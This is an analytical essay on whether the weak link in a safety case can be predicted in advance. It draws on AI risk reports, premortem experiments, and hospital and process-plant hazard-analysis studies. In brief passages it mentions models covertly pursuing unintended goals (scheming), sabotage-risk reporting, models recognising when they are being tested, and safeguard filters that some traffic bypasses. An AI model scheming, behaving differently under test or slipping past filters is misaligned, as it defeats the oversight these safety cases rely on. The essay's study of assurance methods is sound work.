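# Predicting in advance which part of an AI safety case will fail

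## What a safety case is and what counts as predicting its failure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that build aircraft, run nuclear plants or develop self-driving cars write safety cases for the people who decide whether a system may go into service. Since 2024, researchers and AI developers have been adapting the form to large AI models. A safety case depends on several claims, any of which may turn out to be wrong. A team that knew beforehand which claim would fail could spend its time on that claim. We need to define a successful prediction before we can use the record of past accidents to judge whether anyone can know this in advance.

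*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more has to stay below one in ten million. The arguments are claims that together imply the objectives are met. The evidence supports those claims, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and how much it may improve before a new case is needed. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. The developer has to explain why passing the tests means the system is safe, not just show that the team ran the best tests available.

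Engineers from the older tradition are strict about that explanation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to a published AI template that rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on test evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. The missing step often contains an unstated assumption. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence, including test results, comparisons with benchmarks, expert judgement and explanations of why a model behaves as it does.

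### From nuclear plants to AI models

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, assurance in industries such as energy and transport had mostly meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases spread as the alternative. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in goal structuring notation, a kind of flow chart that connects each claim to its support.

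Safety cases are popular, but whether they make anything safer is less clear. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think the method works, that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics accuse it of giving false assurance. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case used only to rubber-stamp a decision.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument for AI safety. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in that order as models grew more powerful. Google DeepMind, for instance, has made an inability argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend.

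Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted safety cases in stages. An earlier version of its policy on catastrophic risk called for an "affirmative case" about misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing the wrong goals) once a model passed a certain threshold in automating AI research. A trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with an internal review and an outside one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model had not passed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now commits to a Risk Report every three to six months.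 Each must cover the threats considered, the evidence about what the models can and tend to do, the safeguards, and the reasoning from all this to an overall level of risk.

The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is structured like a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, many with sub-claims, that lead to an assessment of risk. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is, in full, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Unlike a safety case, however, a Risk Report can conclude that a model poses significant risk and that the benefits justify it. A safety case that ended there would have failed. Anthropic is largely assessing itself here, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, though outside assessment has begun. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the AI agents that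 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in which all four companies took part.

Feakins and colleagues think that most work on AI safety cases has borrowed the name from older industries but left out much of the practice. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped, while AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release. Aircraft are safe, they argue, because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". This difference matters for predicting failure because a case that engineers maintain from the start leaves a dated record of their concerns, while one written just before launch leaves much less to check later.

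### An invented case with five links

Real cases are long and partly redacted, so an invented one is easier to take apart. A developer wants to sell an AI coding assistant to the public for a year, and argues that doing so will not lead to a serious cyberattack. Its staff listed the ways in which an attacker might use the assistant and tested it on each. The assistant turned out to be good at some of the tasks, such as finding known flaws in a program, and the developer built filters that refuse those requests. It failed at others, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and for these the developer built nothing, because there seemed to be nothing to block. The conclusion now needs five things to be true:

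1. The list of threats is complete.
2. The tests draw out the model's full ability.
3. The test setting matches real use.
4. The safeguards work as tested.
5. Monitoring notices change.

Each of these is a link, meaning a claim, assumption or safeguard whose failure alone defeats the conclusion. Real arguments depend on similar links. According to Clymer and colleagues, an inability argument requires a red team that can think of harmful strategies about as well as the users can, training that reliably brings out the model's abilities, and a model that stays incapable for as long as it is in use. They also warn that developers often leave threats out of a safety case and that reviewers may not notice the omission.

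Suppose that the tests were too short, and that with more time the assistant can break into defended networks. The threat is on the list, and the test setting is realistic. The filters work as they did in testing, but nobody built one for this threat. Monitoring would catch a change, but the ability was there from the start. The conclusion fails even though these four links are true. It could also fail if the filters are excellent but part of the traffic never passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* suggests that this second example is realistic.

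Doubt builds up quickly across the five links. If the developer is 95% sure of each link and the links fail independently, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If no two links ever fail together, the chance is only slightly lower, at 75%. If one shared cause breaks either all five or none (a common-cause failure), it is 95%.

Another developer might be 99% sure of four links and 80% sure of the fifth. The chance that all hold is again about 77%, but most of the doubt is about the fifth link. An analyst could identify that link as the most likely to fail, but no analyst could do the same for the first developer, whose five links are equally weak. Whether failure is predictable therefore depends partly on the case rather than the analyst, which people who compare forecasting methods can easily overlook.

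In a real safety case, not every claim is a link whose failure would break the argument. Anthropic supports its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely with four separate lines of reasoning, including experience with earlier models and a direct assessment of the current ones. If one failed, the others might still partly support the claim. Also, when a link breaks, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true. The assistant with the undiscovered ability may go a whole year without a customer who wants to attack anything. An argument can therefore fail without an accident, so accident records, which contain only the failures that hurt someone or came close, can miss it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written about the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion,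 and METR could judge this by reading the report.

### Ways of looking for the weak part

Hazard analysis is any systematic search, before an accident, for ways a system could cause harm. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), one of the most common methods, a team lists how each part or step can fail and scores each failure, usually for how bad it would be, how often it might happen and how hard it would be to detect. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework for AI on methods of this type. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to each part of a process and asks what would happen if, say, the flow in a pipe reversed. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the probabilities of many accident sequences, such as a burst pipe followed by a pump that does not start, into an overall probability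 of loss.

A premortem is a much simpler exercise in which the team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. A red team is a group assigned to attack or break the system to find its weaknesses.

A premortem usually produces an unranked list of possible failures, an FMEA usually produces a ranked one, and a successful red team produces a working attack. These results can be right about different things, so they can't all be judged by the same standard of success.

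### Four grades of prediction

Suppose the coding assistant was tested in one-hour sessions. After release, customers run it for days at a time with their own software tools, and in those long runs it succeeds at attacks it failed at in testing. The part of the safety case that links test results to real use has failed. Did the developer predict that this part would fail?

A prediction gets the lowest grade if the failing part was on the list at all, for instance as a line in the file noting that real use may differ from the tests. For the second grade, the team must also have ranked that part above most others on the list. The third grade requires the right mechanism, such as a note that hour-long tests are weak evidence about runs of several days with outside tools. For the fourth, someone must have acted on the warning by testing longer runs or capping their length.

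These four grades don't always come in order. An engineer can describe the mechanism accurately in an entry that the team ranked thirtieth, and a cautious manager can limit the release out of a vague unease without naming a mechanism. We should still separate the grades, because "they knew" can mean any of the four, and the highest requires much more than the lowest. In its August report, Anthropic names four ways in which its own argument about misalignment might be wrong. Each is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt part of the case. One is that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. If that turns out to be true, Anthropic will have earned the lowest grade by listing it, and whether it earned a higher one will depend on what it did with the entry.

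In the five-link case, earning the lowest grade takes no skill, because the case lists everything that has to hold and so already includes whichever link breaks. Picking a link at random would be right one time in five. An analyst who picks the right one in three cases out of ten has shown very little, since chance alone would do at least that well about a third of the time. Any surprise would also confirm a prediction that the link about the list of threats will fail. The mechanism matters because "we may have missed something" is always correct but tells nobody where to look.

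### Hit rate and precision

Hit rate and precision make the comparison more exact. The hit rate is the share of recorded failures that the analysis had listed, and precision is the share of listed failures that occurred within the period examined.

Suppose a team lists 40 ways a system could fail. Five failures occur over the next two years, and four of them were on the list. The hit rate is four out of five, or 80%, and the precision is four out of 40, or 10%. A second team lists only eight ways the same system could fail and catches three of the five failures, for a hit rate of 60% and a precision of 37.5%. Which list is better depends on how it will be used. If there is money to fix eight things, the shorter list is probably worth more, unless the longer one comes with a good ranking.

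A third team could list 400 failures and catch all five, for a perfect hit rate and a precision of 1.25%. But a long list can achieve a high hit rate by luck. If the system has 500 distinct ways to fail, a random list of 400 will contain, on average, four-fifths of whatever goes wrong, which matches the hit rate of the careful team with 40 entries. In practice nobody knows the total number of ways to fail, so we can't work out how much of a hit rate is luck. Broad wording has the same effect as length. A single entry such as "unexpected user behaviour" could cover half the failures an AI product will ever have.

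Precision misleads in the other direction, because listing a failure that didn't happen isn't necessarily a mistake. If each of the 40 entries had a 5% chance of occurring in any one year, about four would occur in two years, so a perfectly calibrated team should expect a precision of 10%. For rare catastrophes, every team's precision will be close to zero. A team can use its precision to estimate how much of its effort will go into things that would not have happened anyway, but low precision doesn't show that the analysis was bad.

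### Hindsight and the failures that never happen

Most of what people believe about foresight comes from inquiries after accidents, which are a poor guide because the investigators already know what failed. They search the files for anyone who worried about it, and in a large organisation they usually find someone. Suppose a company's staff write 200 warnings a year and two come true. The investigators will quote the memo that predicted each accident and leave out the other 198. Someone who reads the two reports will think the company ignored clear warnings, but for a manager reading the memos as they arrived, each had a 1% chance of coming true.

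Knowing the outcome also changes how people read an old document. Someone who wrote about filters "not performing as intended" might have meant that clever users would talk their way past them. Once it is known that some traffic bypassed the filters altogether, the same line looks like a prediction of that failure. Vague claims are the easiest to reinterpret this way, and they are common in AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims are an improvement, but several depend on phrases like "somewhat likely", and it is hard to say what event would prove such a claim wrong.

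The remedy, which is rarely convenient, is to fix the list, its date and the written criteria for a match before anything happens, and to count every warning, including those about failures that never occurred. Ideally, the person doing the matching would not know which failures occurred.

Prevention distorts the record the opposite way. If somebody acts on a warning, the failure may never happen, and then there is nothing to count. If the team with 40 entries had repaired three of the four listed weaknesses that were going to cause trouble, only two failures would have occurred, one listed and one not. Its hit rate would have dropped from 80% to 50% and its precision from 10% to 2.5%, even though the analysis was the same and the system was safer. Accident records are therefore least able to show the highest grade of prediction, and they mostly preserve warnings that people ignored, heard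 too late or answered with too weak a fix.

Some of the lost evidence can be recovered. Engineers log design changes and the reasons for them, and some industries collect reports of near misses. A red team's finding is stronger evidence, because the team broke the system before anyone repaired it, which proves the weakness was real. A year without failures doesn't show that the warnings worked, because a team would also see one if most of the failures it predicted were never going to happen.

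## Experiments on premortems and on how people list causes of failure

Experiments avoid some of the problems with accident records. The experimenter decides what people see, collects their answers before anyone looks at an outcome, and can give the same plan to another group that uses a different method. Psychologists have tested whether people notice that a list of possible failures is incomplete, and whether imagining that a plan has already failed helps them write a better list.

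### Noticing what a list leaves out

In the best-known experiment on incomplete lists, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that will not start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. This one had six named branches, including the battery, fuel system, ignition system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, and on average they put about eight under "all other problems".

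A second group saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had put about 39 failures in every 100 under those three branches. Moving these failures to "all other problems" should have raised that branch to about 47, but the second group put only 14 there. They assigned the other 33 to the remaining branches, and so judged the battery and the fuel system to be much more common causes of failure than the first group had. Professional mechanics also moved far too few failures to "all other problems", even though they knew about omitted causes such as ignition faults.

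In the invented case of the coding assistant, the first link is the claim that the list of threats is complete. A reviewer who reads a list with a major threat missing will probably judge it nearly as complete as the full list and overrate the threats that remain. Clymer and colleagues warned that reviewers may not notice omissions from AI safety cases, and the fault-tree experiment supports this concern. Asking a reviewer whether anything is missing is therefore a weak test of completeness.

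Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects on people's judgments. But when they split one branch into two, people judged it more important. This is a problem for anyone who ranks the links of a safety case by intuition. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant splits "the safeguards work as tested" into separate claims about filters, account bans and usage limits, but leaves "the list of threats is complete" as a single line. Readers will tend to attribute more of the risk to the safeguards, even though only the layout has changed.

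Hirt and Castellan proposed a more charitable explanation of the car experiment in 1988. They objected that people may redefine the branches they can see, for example by counting an ignition fault as a kind of battery trouble. Participants would then have remembered the missing cause but assigned it to the wrong branch. This may well account for some of the 33 misplaced failures, but it would be of little help to a safety team, because an engineer told to worry about the battery would test the battery rather than the ignition.

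### The claim that premortems improve accuracy by 30%

In a premortem, people write their own list of causes of failure, whereas people in the car experiment judged somebody else's. The psychologist Gary Klein made the method popular in a short magazine article. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of, especially those it would normally be impolitic to mention. Each person reads out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the group has a full list. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

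In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) cites only one experiment in support of the method, published by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in 1989. According to Klein, they found that people are 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" when they imagine that the event has already happened. If this were true, a safety team could improve its predictions by almost a third in an afternoon, without any new data.

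*The premortem*, a chapter on the evidence by Jason Collins, explains that people who imagined an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the experiment did not show that imagining an event as certain helps people "correctly" identify the reasons for it.

They also separated two features that a premortem combines: treating the outcome as certain and looking back on it from the future. Certainty mattered more. When people took an event as certain, they wrote longer explanations and drew more on specific episodes, whether the event was in the past or the future. So a team that wants a longer list of causes can probably skip imagining that it is looking back from the future, as long as it treats the failure as certain.

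Whether a longer list is better depends on the extra entries. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons for failure, two of which would come true, and a premortem brings the list to 13. If the three new reasons are as good as the first ten, the team will on average be right about 2.6 failures, and its precision will stay at 20%. If the new reasons are padding, the team will still be right about two, its precision will drop to about 15%, and someone will have to look into three more reasons that don't matter. The 1989 result is consistent with either case. The new reasons are probably worse than the first ten but better than padding, since people tend to write down their best ideas first.

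The stronger version of the claim has reached people who build AI systems. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for designers, repeats the claim and includes the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) omits that word but describes a 30% gain in the "ability to identify" reasons, which most readers will take to mean accuracy.

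Even the weaker claim that premortems produce more reasons depends on what they are compared with. In an engineering task at Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their group's plan either with a premortem or by describing a worst-case scenario. The two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. In a later experiment there, 82 people judged a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. Describing a worst-case scenario also requires people to imagine things going badly, which makes it a stronger comparison than ordinary discussion, so a small or inconsistent advantage over it isn't surprising. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different types of reasons. A team would probably find a wider range of reasons by using both methods than by using either one twice, though neither experiment tested this.

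### Confidence

The most consistent finding is that premortems make people less confident. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students judged a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions. Some students listed pros and cons, some listed only cons, and some did a premortem. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. The cons-only group is the most useful comparison because those students also thought only about problems, but without assuming that the plan had already failed. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group, where it had also fallen most.

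In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence with a more mundane plan. They had 53 students read an email that warned of a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their university passwords. Students who imagined that the plan had failed completely lost more confidence in it than students who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. The effect was large, about four-fifths of a standard deviation. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did the premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups, although an experiment of that size could easily miss a moderate difference. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the premortem's small change in procedure led to better ideas, but the results they report are ratings of confidence and of how well students understood the plan.

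A premortem could lower people's confidence without improving their judgment, because people who imagine or explain a hypothetical outcome generally come to think it more likely, an effect psychologists call explanation bias. A premortem would therefore probably reduce confidence in a sound plan too, and a team could lose confidence for reasons that were all wrong. To show that the exercise corrects overconfidence, an experimenter has to compare people's confidence with what happens afterwards, which nobody could do with the students' lockdown plan.

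Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, reported that they could find no empirical evidence that premortems reduce overconfidence. They may have missed the lockdown experiment, which Veinott and colleagues had published five years earlier in the proceedings of a conference on crisis response. Strictly read, their statement was still correct, because the experiment showed that confidence fell but not that it had been excessive.

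A general loss of confidence is of limited use for a safety case. If the developer of the coding assistant lowers its confidence in each of the five links from 95% to 90%, the chance that all five hold falls from 77% to 59%, assuming the links fail independently. The developer might reasonably delay the launch, but it still wouldn't know which link to work on.

### What people do with the reasons

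In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer studied the reasons people listed for an imagined outcome and what they did next. The 2,345 participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves a health goal, or, in a small pilot, estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome not specified as good or bad, or imagined nothing. Everyone had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

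The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and fewer on their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. Perhaps it is, but luck does decide a lot of basketball games, so people who blame it may be correct. The health goals are a better test, because people have more control over whether they exercise than over whether a star player gets injured. In all of these cases, one would have to find out why the predictions and goals had failed to tell whether people's reasons were biased or accurate.

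People who did a premortem were no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results, so the method did not help them meet the standard set out earlier for the highest grade of prediction, which requires someone to act on the warning. The reasons they gave may explain this, since a person who expects to fail because of bad luck has no obvious repair to make. A safety team could also blame bad luck, because "the attackers were unusually clever" and "the government changed the rules" are easier to write in a premortem than "our tests were too short".

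The participants in these studies worked on their own predictions and goals, mostly online and for small stakes. Teams in the field may behave differently. At Michigan Technological University, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They did a short premortem before half of the exercises and evaluated their plan in the usual military way before the rest. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to get stuck on one approach. They took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. *Premortem light*, which appears to describe the same exercises, reports that the plans were also better.

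This experiment is the best evidence that premortems help people perform. Its design is good because each team served as its own comparison, but it is small, with far fewer teams than cadets. The result doesn't show that the cadets foresaw the particular mistakes they avoided. They might have done better because a few minutes of imagining failure made them more careful in general, or more willing to drop a plan that wasn't working. The explanation doesn't matter to someone who only wants fewer mistakes, but it matters to a safety team deciding where to spend next month's testing budget, because that team needs evidence that premortems can identify the right mistake in advance.

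Klein's own examples suggest that a premortem can also help by getting people to say what they had kept to themselves. In a project to give computer algorithms to military planners of air campaigns, one team member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting. During the premortem he pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't fit easily on some of the laptops in the field, so the software would take hours to run. The developers had already written a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used it, and the project succeeded.

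One person in that room already knew the size of the laptops and other people had the solution, so nobody had to predict anything difficult. The premortem made it acceptable for them to speak up. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the method, and it implies that premortems help most when people are holding back. A team in which everyone already says what they think, or in which nobody knows about the flaw, should expect less benefit. Klein's stories are also successes that he chose himself, so they can't show how often a premortem finds a problem like this.

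### Whether the reasons come true

Only one of these experiments compared the reasons people gave with a real failure. In *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2016), Gallop and colleagues tested premortems against ordinary brainstorming. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two methods and then had 45 minutes with the same scenario. In it, the navy adds a proximity fuse, which goes off near a target, to a torpedo that previously exploded only on contact. The scenario came from a historical case in which the people responsible had missed serious risks.

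A panel of senior academics scored each team's risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 on both. The premortem teams produced significantly more good risks and more effective changes to the plan. The panel also checked which teams had named the risks that the people in the historical case had missed. *The premortem* reports that the premortem teams did better on this measure too.

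The scores for creativity and plausibility are weak evidence about foresight, because they measure what a panel finds convincing, and a failure that surprises everyone may well have looked implausible beforehand. The match with the historical case is much more relevant and deserves some weight, because working professionals were judging a realistic engineering change and trying to foresee a failure that had really happened. The panel knew what had gone wrong, so it may have read vague entries generously as matches, but it would have been equally generous to both methods.

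The evidence is still thin. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes between 17 and 25 teams. Suppose each method had ten teams, and eight premortem teams but only three brainstorming teams named the historical failure. Even a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the methods were equally good. More importantly, all the teams worked on one scenario, so the experiment can't show whether premortems just happen to suit torpedo fuses, or that particular oversight, however many teams take part.

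Gallop also chose a case in which something had gone wrong, so the premortem teams started from a true assumption. Most plans don't fail spectacularly, but a team that does a premortem on a sound plan will still list many reasons for failure. Measuring precision requires including such plans and counting those reasons too. The torpedo experiment gives some evidence that premortems improve the hit rate compared with brainstorming, but almost none about precision. Gallop did not ask teams which of their risks was the most likely.

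EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, may already have had much of the material for a better test. It reviewed almost eight years of premortems on the department's projects, in which teams had listed up to 60 risks, along with plans for handling them, in about half a day. EFCOG recommended the method as a best practice because it drew out risks far more efficiently than other techniques. Efficiency here is again mostly about the length of the list. But the teams wrote their lists before the projects were finished, and large government projects have records of their delays, overspending and accidents. Researchers could compare the lists with those records to work out a hit rate and a precision for premortems in real use, provided that they also checked which risks the teams had dealt with in time.

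## Hazard analyses compared with incident records

Researchers have compared formal hazard analyses, such as FMEA and HAZOP, with incident records, mostly in hospitals and chemical plants. In most of these studies, the analysts had listed between half and three-quarters of the recorded failures. These percentages are rough because the studies are small and differ in what they count as a match. It is more useful to know which failures the analysts missed and whether they ranked the listed ones sensibly.

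### Two hospital studies

In 2009, teams at two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the teams' lists of possible failures with incident reports that the trust's staff had filed between January 2006 and January 2009. Of 52 reports about the two drugs, 22 fell within the scope of the analysis. Shebl and colleagues counted an incident as identified if the teams had listed a failure of the same type. By that measure, the teams identified 13 of the 22 (59%).

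Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, in which a patient did not get the drug when they should have. This was the most common kind of incident in the reports, and neither team had listed it. In the other two, someone had prescribed the drug by the wrong route. Listing omitted doses would have raised the hit rate to 20 out of 22, or 91%.

The teams understood the work well. A researcher who spent two weeks on the wards with the hospitals' pharmacists mapped the same main steps as the teams had. But an FMEA goes through a process step by step, which may make it easy to overlook a step that nobody carries out. A HAZOP might have done better here, because its users routinely consider "no flow", which is much like an omitted dose. The teams could also have read the trust's incident reports before they started. Shebl and colleagues recommend that FMEA teams use such records as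 well as their own experience.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, ran a similar test on the planning of a precise form of radiotherapy. For the FMEA, a group of oncologists, physicists, dose planners and IT staff listed 63 ways the planning could fail, or failure modes. The department's reporting system had collected 33 relevant near misses over two and a half years. Together the two sources gave 76 failure modes, and the FMEA had missed 13 of them (17%).

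The reported miss rate of 17% understates how much the FMEA missed. It is a share of all 76 failure modes, but 43 of those were known only from the FMEA, so the FMEA could not have missed them. A fairer comparison uses only the 33 recorded near misses. The group had listed 20 of these, a hit rate of 61%, and missed the other 39%. If the group had listed another 100 far-fetched failures that never happened, the reported miss rate would have dropped from 17% to 7%, even though the list covered no more of the near misses. Of the 63 failures the group listed, 20 had occurred, a precision of 32%.

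The two hit rates are close, but this is partly luck. With samples of 22 and 33 incidents, the true rate in either setting could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

Yang and colleagues also scored the 13 missed events, which all ranked in the lower half of the failure modes and were significantly less severe than those the FMEA had identified. This may mean that analysts mostly overlook minor problems, but the missed events were all near misses, and people may judge an event more leniently once they know it did no harm. In the English study, staff who reported incidents described the harm as none or minor, while the FMEA teams mostly gave the matching failures a severity between five and seven out of ten. Shebl and colleagues suspect that the teams sometimes assumed the worst.

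In both studies, the incident records mostly or entirely predate the hazard analysis. The results therefore show how many known types of failure a team thinks of, not how well it predicts future ones. Prediction is probably harder, because some team members may have seen or heard about the past incidents, whereas future failures can come from equipment or software that the hospital doesn't have yet. A team that misses about 40% of what has already gone wrong nearby has little reason to expect to do better when predicting next year's failures.

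Comparing the list with incidents that happened before it was written does have one advantage. Nobody could have used the list to prevent those incidents, so successful repairs can't lower the hit rate, as they did for the hypothetical team that fixed three of its listed weaknesses.

### Causes that analysts miss in process plants

Tests of HAZOP began earlier, in Finland. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, examined HAZOP and a second method, work safety analysis, using three measures. The first was how far independent analysts agreed when they studied the same system. The second, coverage, compared each method's findings with those of other methods, counting only the kinds of hazard that the method is supposed to look for. The third, validity, was the share of hazards in accident reports that the method had also identified.

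*Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, reports 89% coverage and 71% validity for HAZOP. Coverage would be expected to be higher, because it excludes hazards that HAZOP doesn't look for, even though these can cause accidents. The other methods may also have missed some of the same hazards as HAZOP, and any hazard they all missed would not lower its coverage. A safety team that checks its analysis only against other analyses will therefore tend to overrate it. In one of the Finnish case studies, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so experience didn't guarantee a good result either.

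Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, broke the results down by type of cause. They collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. The four methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which concentrates on operators' mistakes) and the management oversight and risk tree (which examines how an organisation controls its risks). Suokas and Pyy judged from the incident descriptions which contributing causes an analysis of the whole plant would have identified, but did not run any of the methods on the plants.

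The methods would have identified an estimated 55% of the causes overall. The share was 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and 33% for management and information causes. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreading of the state of the process were the hardest to find. The methods mostly covered management problems in general terms, without identifying the specific problem behind an incident.

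These figures are probably too high, because someone who already knows that a mechanic refitted a valve incorrectly can easily imagine a team asking about it. But hindsight should inflate all three categories, so it doesn't explain why the methods did twice as well on physical causes as on management. In the coding assistant's safety case, the claim that monitoring detects change depends partly on whether staff read the alerts and have the authority to respond. A method that concentrates on the software could easily miss a failure in either.

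Suokas and Pyy counted causes rather than accidents, which makes a large difference. Suppose an accident needs three causes, and an analysis has an independent 55% chance of finding each one. It has only about a 17% chance of finding all three, but a 91% chance of finding at least one. If removing any one cause would prevent the accident, even a mediocre analysis gives the plant a good chance of preventing it, though the same analysis would be a poor guide to how the accident would unfold.

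### Whether the scores pick out the right failures

A team with 63 failure modes on its list also has to decide where to start. In FMEA, the team scores each failure mode for severity, probability and detectability, usually from one to ten, with ten the worst. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

Shebl and colleagues found little relationship between the hospital teams' probability scores and how often staff had reported the same failures. The teams gave one failure a nine, which meant they expected it every three or four days, but the reporting system listed it as rare. The teams expected most failures at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year.

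The teams may have been more accurate than this suggests, because hospital staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison with patients' records in which reporting systems had picked up about 6% of harmful events. At that rate, a failure that happens every month would be reported less than once a year. Under-reporting could also change the order of the failures if staff report some kinds much more readily than others. An omitted dose, for instance, may be easier to notice than a drip that ran too fast. The hospital data are therefore a reason to doubt the teams' probability scores, but not proof that the scores were wrong.

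The objection to multiplying the scores doesn't depend on incident data. The scores are ordinal, which means they give an order but not the distances between values. Multiplication treats a severity of eight as twice as bad as a severity of four, but the scale only shows that it is worse.

For example, suppose two failures are equally hard to detect. The first is rated four for severity and seven for probability, and the second is rated nine for severity and three for probability. The products are 28 and 27, so the team works on the first failure. If the second failure's severity level had been numbered ten instead of nine, the order of the levels would be the same, but the products would be 28 and 30. The team would work on the second failure instead, even though neither failure had changed.

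Shebl and colleagues describe several related problems, drawing on earlier work by the engineer John Bowles. A failure that scores three for severity and eight on the other two scales gets 192, and so does one that scores eight, three and eight in the same order. If both are one point more severe, the first rises to 256 and the second only to 216. The three scales can produce only 120 different numbers between one and 1,000, so failures with very different scores on the individual scales often get the same number.

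The hospital teams' probability scale shows how much information the multiplication can lose. An eight meant a failure about once a month, and a nine meant one every three or four days. A nine therefore represents eight or nine times as many failures, but it raises the risk priority number by only an eighth. A team could avoid this by multiplying the estimated number of failures per year by the estimated harm from each, although it would still be guessing at most of the inputs. Shebl and colleagues think that collecting objective data on every possible failure would be too slow and expensive, and that teams can discuss failures usefully without scoring them.

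The same flaw affects the reassuring result from the radiotherapy study, because Yang and colleagues used risk priority numbers to place the missed events in the lower half of the ranking. They also found that the missed events were less severe, and this finding deserves more weight because it does not depend on multiplying scores.

### What two lists can show about missing hazards

Without good incident records, researchers can at least check whether two analyses of the same system agree. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, held two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff members spent two hours on a structured what-if exercise, a form of brainstorming with set prompts, while five others with similar jobs spent six hours on a healthcare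 version of FMEA. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

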